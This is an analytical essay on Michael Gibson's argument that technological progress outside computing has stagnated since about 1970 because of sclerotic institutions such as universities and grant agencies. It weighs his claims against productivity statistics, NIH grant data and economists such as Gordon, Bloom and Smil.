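# Michael Gibson on technological stagnation and AI

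## Who is Michael Gibson, and what does he mean by stagnation?

Michael Gibson is an American venture capitalist and writer who argues that scientific and technological progress outside computing has slowed markedly since about 1970. This claim, known as the stagnation thesis, predates his work, and he credits it to Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who employed him from 2010 to 2015. Gibson blames much of the slowdown on failing institutions, especially universities. His own contributions are *Paper Belt on Fire* (2022), a book that mixes memoir with manifesto, and a career spent paying young people to pursue alternatives to college.

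### From Oxford to the 1517 Fund

Gibson expected to become a philosophy professor. His publisher, Encounter Books, describes him as working towards a doctorate at Oxford before his "academic apostasy". He says in The Investor's Podcast's *Thiel Fellowship & Startup Investing* (2023) that he came to see academic philosophy as exhausted, with only small refinements to existing views left to make. He dropped out and found a job at *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by MIT. In 2007 the magazine sent him to interview Max Levchin, PayPal's former chief technology officer. Through Levchin he learned of a circle of former PayPal people, Thiel among them, that was by then starting rocket and electric-car companies. Gibson wrote to Thiel's hedge fund but got no reply.

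He got a job with Thiel about eighteen months later, through his volunteer work for the Seasteading Institute, a Thiel-funded nonprofit that wants to help people found communities on the ocean. At one of its festivals he met Thiel's staff, who mentioned an opening for a researcher and writer. At the interview he and Thiel talked about philosophy, not finance. Thiel hired him as an analyst who would also help teach a course at Stanford Law School. The show notes to Going Deep with Aaron's *Learning from Peter Thiel, Starting a VC Fund and Investing in Youth* describe it as a course on sovereignty and technological change.

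Gibson's first day was 27 September 2010. That morning a colleague told him that on the previous night's flight from New York, Thiel's team had come up with a plan to pay people to leave college. Thiel announced it on stage at a technology conference the same day, while the details were still being settled backstage. It became the Thiel Fellowship, which offered $100,000 each to twenty people a year, who had to be 19 or younger when they applied and out of school when they took the money. Gibson ran it for five years with Danielle Strachman, who had founded a charter school in San Diego.

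In 2015 the two of them left to start a venture fund on the same principle, this time taking a stake in the companies. The 1517 Fund backs dropouts, people who never went to college, and scientists working outside the usual channels, with first investments of between $50,000 and $1 million. It is named after the year Martin Luther published his Ninety-Five Theses against the sale of indulgences, papers that the Church sold with a promise of salvation. The fund's founders think universities do something similar by selling diplomas, expensive pieces of paper that people buy because they believe they are lost without them. On the 500th anniversary of Luther's theses, Gibson nailed theses of his own to the administration buildings of leading colleges, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of his memoir.

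### The Paper Belt

The book's title comes from what Gibson has said about himself for years, that he is dedicated to setting the "Paper Belt" on fire. He writes that the name will come to stand for the paper-based industries between Washington and Boston, as the Rust Belt stands for the hollowed-out industries of the American Midwest. Washington prints money, visas and laws; companies incorporate on paper in Delaware; New York prints the media; and Harvard and MIT print diplomas.

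It is unclear who coined the phrase "Paper Belt". Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and friend of Gibson's, used it in a 2013 talk about Silicon Valley's "ultimate exit" from the United States. Wash Park Prophet's *The Paper Belt* (2022) reproduces passages from the talk in which he introduces it as his own term. In Frontlines' *Navigating SVB's Collapse*, Gibson traced the idea to about 2012 or 2013, when he and Srinivasan were watching Bitcoin and forecasting where technology would go, but he left open who came up with it. The two men use the term slightly differently. Srinivasan's belt has four cities, including Los Angeles for film and music, and he argued that software was about to take over their industries. Gibson leaves out Los Angeles and adds Delaware, so his version is less about entertainment and more about documents that carry authority.

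Paper matters to Gibson because its value depends entirely on trust in the people who vouch for it. Harvard can confirm that a diploma is genuine, and issuing one also signals to employers that the holder is worth something. Gibson told Frontlines that the Federal Reserve similarly vouches for the value of a government bond. If the public stops trusting the experts inside these institutions, the paper loses its value. He says he wants to reform the institutions or build alternatives.

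The sentence predicts that the Paper Belt will decline over "the next ten years", but that wording was already in Gibson's profile around the start of 2017. It reappeared in the book in 2022 and remains on the fund's website, so the forecast has no fixed end date. Astral Codex Ten, a mostly sympathetic reviewer, judged the belt to be "at best barely smoldering".

### Four claims

Gibson's thesis in the book has four parts. He starts by crediting nearly everything good in life to scientific knowledge, practical skill and wisdom, and his examples include long lives, material comfort, clear skies and deep philosophy. Taken strictly, this is a very strong claim, but the rest of the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a long slowdown in discovery leaves people much worse off.

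Gibson writes that progress in science, know-how and wisdom has "flatlined for far too long", and that since about 1971 it has come nowhere near the rate we needed, though he exempts computers and smartphones. He is judging progress by two standards. The historical one compares the years after 1971 with the years before, and the other compares what we have discovered with what our problems demand. Progress could be as fast as ever and still fall short of what we need, and no economic series could show whether it does. In conversation Gibson mostly defends the historical claim, and in milder words than the book's. In Narratives' *Governance, Modernity, and the West with Michael Gibson* (2021), he did not deny that there had been progress since 1971, but said it had come much more slowly outside communications. This milder claim is more defensible, and it is the one worth testing.

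Gibson described the stagnation sector by sector in a 2022 interview with City Journal. He called fracking a major energy innovation but said fusion and deep geothermal power had not arrived. He said medicine had not cured cancer after forty or fifty years of a declared war on it, and new drugs brought small gains and many side effects. He also said passengers had travelled more slowly since the supersonic Concorde retired. He is not precise about when the stagnation began, giving 1971 in the book and 1973 in that interview, and he has never tied his case to one event of either year. He recommended that the Narratives audience visit a website that collects charts of wages and of health and tuition costs, whose trends all shift in the early 1970s.

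Gibson treats education as both an example of stagnation and a cause of it. American schools spend three to four times as much per student as they did a generation or more ago, he says, and students learn little more for it. On Narratives, he gave the example of a college poetry seminar, which may well be profound today but is hardly four times as profound as it was in 1975. He also argues that creativity has declined in just about every field because we have not learned how to teach better. But schools might have stagnated, as house-building has, without slowing progress in physics or medicine.

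Last, he claims that the fate of civilization depends on replacing or reforming "unreliable and corrupted institutions", including the local public school and the whole Ivy League. He admits that his methods for doing so may be misguided, but he expresses no doubt about the diagnosis.

### What he takes from Thiel

Thiel argued the stagnation thesis in "The End of the Future", an essay published in *National Review* in October 2011. His venture firm, Founders Fund, complained in a manifesto the same year that we wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, then the length limit of a Twitter post. Some months before Thiel's essay, the economist Tyler Cowen had published a short book, *The Great Stagnation*, arguing that America had used up its easy gains, such as free land and the first great expansion of schooling. On Cowen's account nobody in particular was to blame for the slowdown, but Thiel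 was readier to blame regulation and a culture that had lost its ambition. The fellowship grew out of the same worry. *The Thiel Foundation*, a Stanford business school case study (Arrillaga-Andreessen, 2017), traces the foundation behind the fellowship to Thiel's frustration that society had stopped prioritizing scientific progress.

Thiel sums up the thesis as a contrast between bits and atoms. He says progress continued in software and data but stalled in the physical world of power stations, aircraft, drugs and buildings. Astral Codex Ten, summarizing this view, which Gibson shares, adds that the two diverged because software isn't bound by geography and governments find it comparatively hard to regulate or extort. The contrast also explains why so few people notice a slowdown. As Gibson told City Journal, people hear "technology" and think of smartphones, whereas the Greek *techne* meant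 any craft or way of doing things, including shipbuilding and governing.

Gibson adopts nearly all of this, along with Thiel's interest in the French theorist René Girard, whose idea of mimetic competition holds that people who compete for the same prizes grow more alike. He differs from Thiel mainly in giving education more weight. Thiel presumably cares about education too, since he paid for the fellowship, but Gibson's book puts schools and universities at the centre of its case and treats energy and transport as further examples. In *The 1517 Rebellion*, a 2025 interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, Gibson said he chose the book's title because he thought the failure of universities was as serious as the other institutional failures of the past fifty years. He complained there less about campus politics than about universities stifling creativity.

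This emphasis doesn't quite fit the borrowed framework, because a poetry seminar can't usefully be classed as either bits or atoms. If Gibson is right, the seminar now costs several times more and is no better. That is a complaint about value for money, and it could be true even in a world of rapid invention. He also extends his claim beyond technology, counting wisdom and philosophy among the things that have stopped advancing, though he offers far less evidence about them.

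Gibson also added the book's long final chapter, "The Invisible College". He could not find a plain account of the leading unsolved problems in each field, so he wrote one. In his Econlib review of the book, Arnold Kling lists the fields as energy, transport, health, education, fresh water, crop yields, clean air and human flourishing. The chapter is for teenagers who want to start at the research frontier, where nobody yet has the answers, and work out afterwards what there is to learn.

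### Two measures of productivity

Gibson thinks the case for stagnation is easiest to grasp through a single life. His great-grandmother was born into a world without radio, cars or aircraft, and lived to see a man on the moon before she died in 1980. No one born in 1970 could tell a story quite like hers. But this comparison depends on which inventions one counts, so economists prefer to look at productivity, which has two common measures.

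Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery makes 100 loaves in 10 hours of work, its labour productivity is 10 loaves an hour. That figure can rise because the bakers find a better method or because the owner buys a second oven, but Gibson counts only the better method as progress.

Total factor productivity is an attempt to separate the two. Economists start from a simple description of how an economy turns capital and labour into output:

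Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours worked, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. A is total factor productivity, a multiplier for how much the economy gets out of a given quantity of both. Nobody can observe A directly. Rewriting the equation in growth rates gives the growth-accounting formula, which finds it by subtraction:

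growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose that output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, and that α is 0.3. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.7, and the remaining 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity. Labour productivity grows by about 2 percent, which is output growth minus the growth in hours. Of those 2 points, 1.1 come from total factor productivity and 0.9 from workers having more capital to work with.

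Gibson relied on this measure in the Narratives interview, though he called it rough. Citing figures from memory, he said it rose steadily from 1900 to 1970, for a fourfold gain, and then rose by something like 20 percent afterwards. A fourfold gain over seventy years is about 2 percent a year, while 20 percent over the following fifty years is under 0.4 percent a year. So he is describing a roughly fivefold slowdown, which is a much more exact claim than "flatlined" and can be checked against official statistics.

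They can do so only within limits. Because total factor productivity is whatever remains after the subtraction, it includes the effects of better management, the business cycle and measurement errors as well as new technology. It also combines bits and atoms unless someone calculates it industry by industry. It is weakest on education, the subject Gibson cares about most. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its measure of labour for workers' education, so the gains from a better-educated workforce largely count as more labour instead of higher productivity. Its main series covers only private business, so it excludes public schools and nonprofit universities.

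## Why does he blame institutions?

Productivity figures can show a slowdown but not its cause. Gibson blames institutional sclerosis, in which institutions harden until rules, vested interests and caution block new work. He has a general theory of why countries lose their lead in technology, and he specifically criticizes how American grant agencies and universities choose people.

### Cardwell's law

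The British historian Donald Cardwell noticed that countries never stay highly inventive for long by historical standards. Human Progress quotes his remark, now called Cardwell's law. Italy led in the early Renaissance, Spain and Holland a century later, then Britain and Germany, then the United States. The law doesn't explain this pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the book, Gibson and Thiel think that established powers either suppress an innovation because it threatens them or take so much of its proceeds that it dies. Economists call the second practice rent-seeking. In their view, invention flourishes only where the powerful don't notice it or can't reach it.

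According to National Review's *Venture Capital Turns on the Elites*, Gibson thinks talented people rise to power on merit and then grow complacent because no new idea or technology challenges them. They use their resources to keep newcomers out, which makes new ideas rarer and their own position safer. He accepts that competition and new entrants can break the cycle.

One of Gibson's cases is Hong Kong. He credits John Cowperthwaite, its financial secretary in the 1960s, with lifting tens of millions of people out of poverty. (Hong Kong has never had more than about 7.5 million inhabitants, so Gibson is presumably counting people elsewhere whom the example influenced.) Gibson also admires Cowperthwaite for refusing to compile official economic statistics from 1961 to 1971. Cowperthwaite refused because he feared that publishing them would bring pressure to intervene. The Economist's *Meet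 the invisible hand behind Hong Kong's rise* (2017) describes intense pressure on him to join other governments in nationalisation, central planning and heavy public spending.

But Cowperthwaite was himself the established power, an appointed colonial official who chose restraint. His government was also not consistently hands-off. *The Shek Kip Mei Myth*, a book on the origins of public housing in Hong Kong, describes such housing as the colony's main solution to the need for shelter. The bigger problem is that Hong Kong in the 1960s grew largely by adopting methods that richer countries already had. Its success is evidence about how a poor place catches up, while Cardwell's law is about places already ahead. The same is true of Shenzhen's early decades. The Chinese state itself opened Shenzhen, the first of the country's special economic zones, which Gibson says have "prolonged the existence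 of a frontier".

Open land on the original American frontier gave settlers freedom. It also gave people in the east somewhere else to go, which limited how much eastern institutions could pressure them. But the 1890 census found no continuous frontier line left, and by Gibson's own reckoning productivity still rose steadily from 1900 to 1970. Something other than open land must have kept institutions from becoming sclerotic during those eighty years.

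Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, adds two modern cases. New York gave up on an airport rail link after eight years of planning, when the price had reached $2.4 billion, and San Francisco requires 87 permits to build houses. He doesn't attribute either case to Gibson, so they shouldn't count as Gibson's evidence. The examples of Cowperthwaite and the Chinese zones come from the book.

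Even with better examples, Cardwell's law would not be enough to explain stagnation. The law predicts that technological leadership will move between countries. When Italy lost its lead, another country took over, and the world's stock of techniques kept growing. The stagnation thesis is that progress slowed and no other country made up the difference. That would require the same hardening across the rich countries at roughly the same time, but Gibson's detailed evidence covers only the United States.

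### Who gets the research money

Gibson writes that grant-making bodies protect themselves by funding "the established over the new, the prestigious over the experimental". In a passage that Econlib quotes, his example is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. He says it gives 2 percent of its money to scientists younger than 35.

He is about right. Ronald Daniels (2015), in *A generation at risk*, calculated from NIH data that scientists under 36 received 5.6 percent of the agency's grant money in 1980 and 1.3 percent in 2012. Daniels, then president of Johns Hopkins, was as worried about the trend as Gibson, who doubts that Johns Hopkins and other universities are worth the billions they collect in grants.

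But young scientists could get a small share of the money simply because few of them apply. Suppose 1,000 scientists apply for grants of equal size, 20 of them are under 35, and the agency funds one in five applicants from each age group. The young scientists would win 4 of the 200 grants, or 2 percent of the money, even though they had the same chance as everyone else. To show that reviewers prefer older scientists, Gibson would need to compare the success rates of younger and older applicants.

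Those comparisons show a small gap in success rates. According to the National Academies, scientists aged 36 or under submitted 17.2 percent of the 1985 applications for the R01, the NIH's standard grant for an independent project. They succeeded 33.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.4 percent for those aged 37 to 40. Daniels compared applicants aged 45 and under with older ones over 21 years and found that the younger group had a lower success rate in 20 of them, by up to three percentage points. Equal rates would have given the younger group almost 1,000 more grants over a decade. NIH (2026) reports that 18.9 percent of early-stage applicants won an award in 2025, compared with 19.6 percent of established ones.

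So the young get little money mainly because few of them apply. That weakens the charge against reviewers, but Gibson has a better complaint, that the system keeps people from applying until middle age. The "early-stage" applicants in the 2025 figures had a median age of 40, so their near-equal success doesn't show how a 25-year-old would do. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) reports that the median age at a first major grant is about 42, level since 2021 after big rises in the 1990s and 2000s. These figures support what Gibson told Jim O'Shaughnessy in 2025, that scientists might wait until 40 for a first shot at their own experiment.

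Much of the wait comes before anyone reviews a proposal, because scientists usually need a faculty post before they can hold an R01. Daniels reports that among those with medical degrees, the average age at first grant rose by about seven and a half years after 1980, and the age at first medical school appointment rose by four to five. One reason is that senior scientists rely on trainees to do most of the laboratory work, so they train far more people than there are professorships, and those without one wait in temporary posts. Reviewers' caution adds to the delay, since they want preliminary data that a young scientist can hardly produce without the grant. Gibson talks about this caution but says little about the job market.

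In 2025, newcomers more than ten years past their final degree did worst, with 10.0 percent winning an award. Their median age was 49. NIH gives priority to early-stage applicants, but nobody does the same for this group. Their proposals may have been weaker, but the pattern fits better with Gibson's claim that funders favour established applicants over new ones than with his claim that they favour the old over the young.

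### The admissions contest

Gibson argues that universities begin to stifle creativity before students enrol. He draws on Girard's idea that rivals grow alike. In the O'Shaughnessy interview, he traced the rivalry to envy and applied the idea to American teenagers. He said they compete on a huge scale to impress admissions committees, so they all shape themselves to the same pattern, good at finishing tasks and taking tests. People who are alike then have fewer new ideas, a point Gibson thinks may be Thiel's addition to Girard. He called this "character-deforming effect" the most serious way in which universities stifle creativity.

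He sees the same uniformity in universities. He said America's roughly 4,500 colleges all seem to share one point of view, partly because they hire each other's graduates. He thinks physics once had national styles, and that quantum mechanics owed something to those of its German, Viennese and Swiss founders. He also worries that selection weeds out people with many odd beliefs, such as a belief in UFOs, when the same habit of mind might have led them to a useful idea.

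These are two different mechanisms. If the contest deforms people, dropping out at 19 comes too late, because the damage happened at school. If universities merely select conformists, someone else can still find the original thinkers they passed over. Gibson's fund depends on the second being at least partly true, but some of his successes won the contest first. The James G. Martin Center's *What's the "Paper Belt" and Why Set It on Fire?* retells his story of a student named Ari, who left MIT for a Thiel Fellowship because he was paying for courses on things he already knew. Ari later created Workflow, an app that Apple bought in 2017.

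O'Shaughnessy pointed out that a grant from Gibson had itself become a status symbol people pursue. Gibson replied that status-seeking doesn't worry him as long as the problems are hard, and that he would love a world in which 10,000 people thought it cool to work on fusion or cancer. His answer is sensible, but it concedes a lot. If competition over fusion is healthy, then imitation is harmful only when the prize is a poor one, and he is objecting to what admissions committees reward.

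O'Shaughnessy ended by asking Gibson which two ideas he would plant in every mind on Earth, and one of his answers was that "IQ is not creativity". He believes intelligence matters up to a threshold, beyond which creativity is a separate faculty. The Thiel Fellowship at first asked applicants for their scores on the SAT, the college entrance test, and found that the scores were poor predictors of how people would fare. But applicants for such a programme are presumably an unusually able group, and a test loses much of its predictive power when nearly everyone scores high. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of scoring among professional basketball players, even though tall people are much more likely to turn professional. The fellowship's experience is a good reason not to rank finalists by test score, but it is weak evidence about how intelligence relates to invention in the population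 at large.

HEPI, a British think tank on higher education, similarly judges that the book as a whole is much stronger on backing brilliant outsiders than on what is systemically wrong with universities.

### Is there a youthful prime?

Gibson also wants people to see creativity as perishable. He thinks inventors, like athletes, have a prime, and that institutions keep them from inventing during it. In a March 2026 essay for City Journal, "How to Break America's Great Scientific Stagnation", he cites Einstein, who was 26 in his great year of 1905, and Newton, who was 23 or 24 when he developed calculus. He asks readers to imagine baseball players' career statistics if nobody could play before 30.

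For evidence beyond famous names, Gibson cites the economist Benjamin Jones. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones studied Nobel laureates and notable inventors and found that the age of great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Innovators at the end of the century were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas than those at the start, and they didn't make up for the delay by producing more in later life. Gibson quotes Jones's estimate that this reduced their potential for new discoveries by about 30 percent.

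Jones supports Gibson's claim of a loss but attributes it to the burden of knowledge rather than to institutions. In his account, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the research frontier, so it trains for longer and specialises more narrowly. If Jones is right, someone given a grant at 22 doesn't yet know enough to use the freedom it brings. Daniels doubts that this justifies the delay. He argues that knowledge has been accumulating for centuries, yet universities trusted young scientists with their own laboratories until quite recently, and that computers have made knowledge easier to search. Gibson's reply, which AIER quotes from the book, is that education is slow to bring students to the frontier "not because it's difficult, but because there's no urgency". He has since suggested that AI tutoring is getting them there faster. Gibson's remedy depends on how much training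 time is wasted, but nobody has cleanly separated that from the time that is necessary.

It is also uncertain whether the quality of ideas declines with age. Sinatra, Wang, Deville and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their publications. On this account, if breakthroughs are more common early in careers, it is because scientists publish more then. Output can fall for reasons other than mental decline, such as running a department.

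The evidence on company founders goes against his view. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones, Kim and colleagues (2020) used US administrative records to identify 2.7 million people who, between 2007 and 2014, started companies that later hired at least one employee. Their average age at founding was 41.9. For founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies, the average was 45.0, with similar results in high-technology industries and start-up hubs. A 50-year-old founder was about 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to build one of these top companies. Founders who had previously worked in the same industry were also much more likely to succeed.

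Gibson can fairly answer that he picks exceptions, and that an average over millions of founders doesn't tell him whether a particular 19-year-old is worth backing. The study also measured company growth, not invention. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with a general rule that talent declines early. Gibson has a plausible case that late starts do harm in science, but in business he would do better to argue that young founders are underpriced because other investors overlook them than that they are at their best.

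### Money, freedom and another kind of proof

Gibson's remedy is to give individuals money earlier and with fewer conditions. His City Journal essay makes five proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most non-medical fields and has a budget of nearly $9 billion. He wrote them for Jim O'Neill, President Trump's nominee to run the NSF. Gibson discloses that O'Neill introduced him to Thiel in 2010.

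Gibson wants a version of the Thiel Fellowship for science that would cut the age at first grant by two decades, to between 20 and 25. To speed up review, he would test a partial lottery among applications that pass a quick screen, and a network of scouts who pick recipients without interviews and give credentials almost no weight. Scouts would serve two years and then hand over to someone outside their own circle, to prevent patronage. He also wants grants for "renegade" scientists tied to a list of major unsolved problems, free public access to papers that taxpayers fund, and a cap on the overhead that universities charge.

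A lottery makes sense if nobody can tell which good proposal will pay off, while scouts make sense if some people can. That is a reason to try both, as Gibson suggests, and compare the results. A 2018 survey cited by Scientific American supports the complaint about wasted time, with researchers reporting that they spent more than 40 percent of their time on administration of all kinds. The director of the NIH, Jay Bhattacharya, shares some of the wider diagnosis. The Natural Historian's *Gold-Standard Science Requires More Than Crisis Rhetoric* (2026) notes that he names scientific stagnation as a problem and wants a funding strategy that can favour riskier ideas.

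Gibson's claim about overhead is weaker. He says a university takes more than half of a scientist's grant. Universities do often negotiate rates above 50 percent, but the rate is applied to a project's direct costs and added to them. At 55 percent, a project with $100,000 of direct costs brings in $155,000, of which overhead is about 35 percent. Gibson also implies that overhead all goes to flower beds and diversity staff, which it doesn't. Daniels, who had a university's budget to defend, argues that grants don't cover the full cost of research, and that universities' own share of that cost rose from 8.7 percent in 1962 to 19.4 percent in 2012.

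None of this is close to happening at the NSF. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* that the agency had been without a director since April 2025. According to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026), a Senate committee pulled its vote on O'Neill's nomination on 18 November 2026 because its Republican chairman was concerned that O'Neill had not done enough to stand up for science.

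Gibson's own fund can act without the Senate. Its Flux programme helps scientists start research and development outside the university and turn the work into a company. The name comes from the flux capacitor in *Back to the Future*, in which, as Strachman told O'Shaughnessy, a mad scientist and a 17-year-old change the course of the world together. Flux is more modest than the rhetoric about burning the Paper Belt, since it takes people universities have already trained and gives them somewhere else to work.

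O'Shaughnessy suggested to the pair that founders without degrees end up hiring PhDs once the work gets hard. Gibson answered that almost everyone with that level of knowledge went through a university because there was no other route, and he predicted that people would one day prove their knowledge in some other way. They also discussed an independent body that could certify what someone knows, wherever they learned it.

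Such a body would address Alexander's objection that employers will assume the worst about an able person who skips college, because most people without a degree couldn't get in, couldn't pay or didn't finish. Thiel Fellows avoid this problem because the fellowship is itself a credential, but it takes only about twenty people a year.

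## Does the evidence support his diagnosis?

Gibson is largely right that progress slowed, which is the easiest part of his case to check. The evidence that institutions caused the slowdown is much thinner, so he could be wrong about the reason. Even if both claims are true, the success of his dropouts may not prove either.

### How large was the slowdown?

The best-known long-run figures come from Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University and the author of *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). As American Affairs' *Superstars or Black Holes* reports them, US total factor productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. The gap looks small until it compounds over fifty years:

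1.019^50 ≈ 2.6  1.006^50 ≈ 1.35

After half a century at the first rate, an economy gets 2.6 times as much output from the same capital and labour, compared with 1.35 times as much at the second.

Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, also split growth in output per hour into its sources. Rising education and extra capital per worker added roughly as much after 1970 as before, so almost all of the slowdown came from slower growth in total factor productivity.

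Gibson, speaking from memory, cited a fourfold gain between 1900 and 1970 and about 20 percent since. Gordon's rates imply a gain of a little under threefold from 1900 to 1970, then about 30 percent by 2014. Growth therefore slowed roughly threefold, not fivefold as Gibson's numbers imply. Growth was also uneven before 1970, and between 1890 and 1920 it was about as slow as it has been since 1970.

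The Bureau of Labor Statistics series for private nonfarm business shows when growth changed. The figures are average annual percentage growth.

| Period | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Gibson's word "flatlined" fits only 1973 to 1981. Productivity grew as fast from 1997 to 2005 as in the 1950s, then slowed again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest release, *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), puts annual growth at 0.6 percent for 2007–19 and 1.0 percent for 2019–25. That improvement still leaves growth at about half its 1960s rate, and the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) found no strong evidence yet of a lasting change.

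Industry data partly support the contrast between bits and atoms. According to the Cato Institute, the industries that produce information technology made up only 2.5 percent of output over the postwar period but account for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. In construction, value added per worker was 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to American Affairs. But the information technology industries include factories that make chips and computers, and chipmaking, which is physical manufacturing, has seen some of the fastest progress of the past fifty years.

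### What the measure misses

A common objection to the stagnation thesis is that official output figures leave out much of what new technology does for people, such as free online maps and encyclopedias. Gordon agrees that they leave out a great deal, but thinks they left out more before 1970. They missed most of the value of clean running water and indoor bathrooms. They also missed the steep fall in infant deaths, from more than one baby in five in 1890 to fewer than one in a hundred after 1950. There was no consumer price index for cars before 1936, so the statistics could not fully reflect early improvements in them. In later decades statisticians tracked changes in the quality of cars and computers with some care.

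The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose results Gordon discusses, put a value on falling death rates and found that including it tripled the growth of income per person in both 1900–29 and 1929–50. A fuller measure of growth would therefore probably make the slowdown look worse. That conclusion rests partly on Gordon's judgement about the years since 1970, and he offers no matching calculation for those years.

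The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites economists who think the financial crisis of 2008 also held total factor productivity down, because firms with weak sales cut research and put off adopting new methods. Its article compares total factor productivity to dark matter, whose effects cosmologists can measure without knowing what it is. The Bureau says that after more than a decade of work, economists still cannot fully explain the slowdown that began in 2005. Gibson comes close to offering a single cause for the whole period since 1970, which would be claiming to know more than the specialists do.

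### Inventions that happen only once

Gordon doesn't blame anyone for the slowdown. He argues that inventors in the late nineteenth century produced a unique cluster of "Great Inventions", above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, and that their main benefits took until about 1970 to spread. A country can move from horses to engines only once. Later advances were dazzling but mostly confined to entertainment, communication and information, while food, housing, transport and health improved more slowly. Thiel and Gibson describe nearly the same pattern, but Gordon thinks the technologies themselves account for it.

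Gordon has also rejected an institutional explanation. Three economists, Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson, criticized his book for failing to connect American institutions to the pace of invention. Gordon replied that institutions such as the patent system had been fairly stable, and that inventors of things like the telephone were responding to technological opportunities. But his reply concerns the rise of invention in the nineteenth century, so it leaves open whether institutions that got worse later could have slowed invention down.

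The 1930s and 1940s are harder for Gibson to explain. Gordon calls 1929 to 1950 a "great leap forward" in total factor productivity, and Crafts notes that government regulation grew explosively in the same decades. Gordon credits unions, higher wages and wartime production, including factories that the government paid for, but Crafts doubts that explanation. Either way, the rapid growth of regulation did not stop productivity from rising fast. Gibson could answer that the rules of the 1970s were more harmful, since a minimum wage, for example, doesn't stop anyone from building a reactor. He would then have to say which rules did the damage, and most of those would have little to do with universities.

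*Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) documents slower growth in Western Europe and the richer parts of East Asia as well as the United States. This strengthens the claim that progress slowed, since no other country took over the lead, but it weakens an explanation based on the Ivy League and the National Institutes of Health, which are American.

### Ideas that cost more to find

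Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation that many models of growth share:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides how fast a product or industry improves by how much research goes into it. Its clearest case is computer chips. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the resulting decline in growth per researcher, about 7 percent a year, and describes the same pattern of rising effort and falling returns in crop yields.

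For the United States as a whole, research productivity falls about 5 percent a year. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes the economists as saying that it halves every 13 years. At that pace, a country needs about 14 times as much research effort after fifty years just to keep growing at the same rate (2^(50/13) ≈ 14). Enough extra research can make up for ideas getting harder to find, as it did in chips, but growth slows when the extra effort falls short.

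Gibson could accept all of these numbers and still blame institutions, because growth per researcher would fall whether the remaining problems are harder or universities and grant agencies waste more of their scientists' time. But the second explanation doesn't fit the chip industry well. Private companies do much of the work, they compete fiercely, and chips are central to the one sector that Gibson exempts from stagnation. Yet research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole. If returns shrink that quickly where the institutions are healthy by his own account, harder problems must explain a good part of the decline elsewhere.

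His remedy also fits poorly with this account, in which a country keeps growing by training more and more researchers, because nearly all researchers now train at universities.

### Physical limits

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy and technology, thinks the fast decades were the anomaly, an argument Tanner Greer summarizes on the blog The Scholar's Stage. Between 1867 and 1914, inventors came up with technologies such as steam turbines, electric motors, transformers, aluminium smelting, reinforced concrete and synthetic ammonia, and people still live in the civilization these made possible. An engineer from 1800 would have found the electrical system of 1900 almost incomprehensible, while Edison would have recognized nearly every major part of the grid a century later. The comparison resembles Gibson's story about his great-grandmother, but Smil takes it to show that the transformation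 she lived through was a one-time event.

Smil also distinguishes computing from everything else on physical grounds. Engineers could keep shrinking computer hardware because a bit of information can be stored in something extremely small, but they can't shrink a passenger or a house. The political scientist Jon Askonas, in American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, gives Smil's rates of improvement over the past half-century as about 35 percent a year for computing and 1 to 2 percent for crop yields, travel speeds, energy efficiency and the like. Over fifty years, the slower rates multiply performance by 1.6 to 2.7 and the faster one by roughly three million, which makes ordinary progress look like stagnation by comparison. (Askonas prints ten billion, which would need a rate nearer 60 percent.)

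Gibson treats the retirement of Concorde, one of his favourite examples, as a sign of decline. But drag rises steeply with speed, so even in a society with perfect institutions, a supersonic airliner would need a very narrow cabin and have few seats over which to spread its costs.

Askonas sympathised with the argument of Smil's *Invention and Innovation* (2023) when he began the book, but rejected it by the end. He thinks Smil's own cases show people choosing to stop developing technologies. Airships would eventually have lost to aeroplanes, but the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937 ended their use early because newsreels showed the fire in cinemas across America. Most of those aboard survived. The ship's designers had meant to fill it with helium, which doesn't burn, but American law restricted the supply. For nuclear power, Askonas blames alarmist opposition, and the replacement of an agency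 meant to build reactors with one meant to make them safe, more than technical defects.

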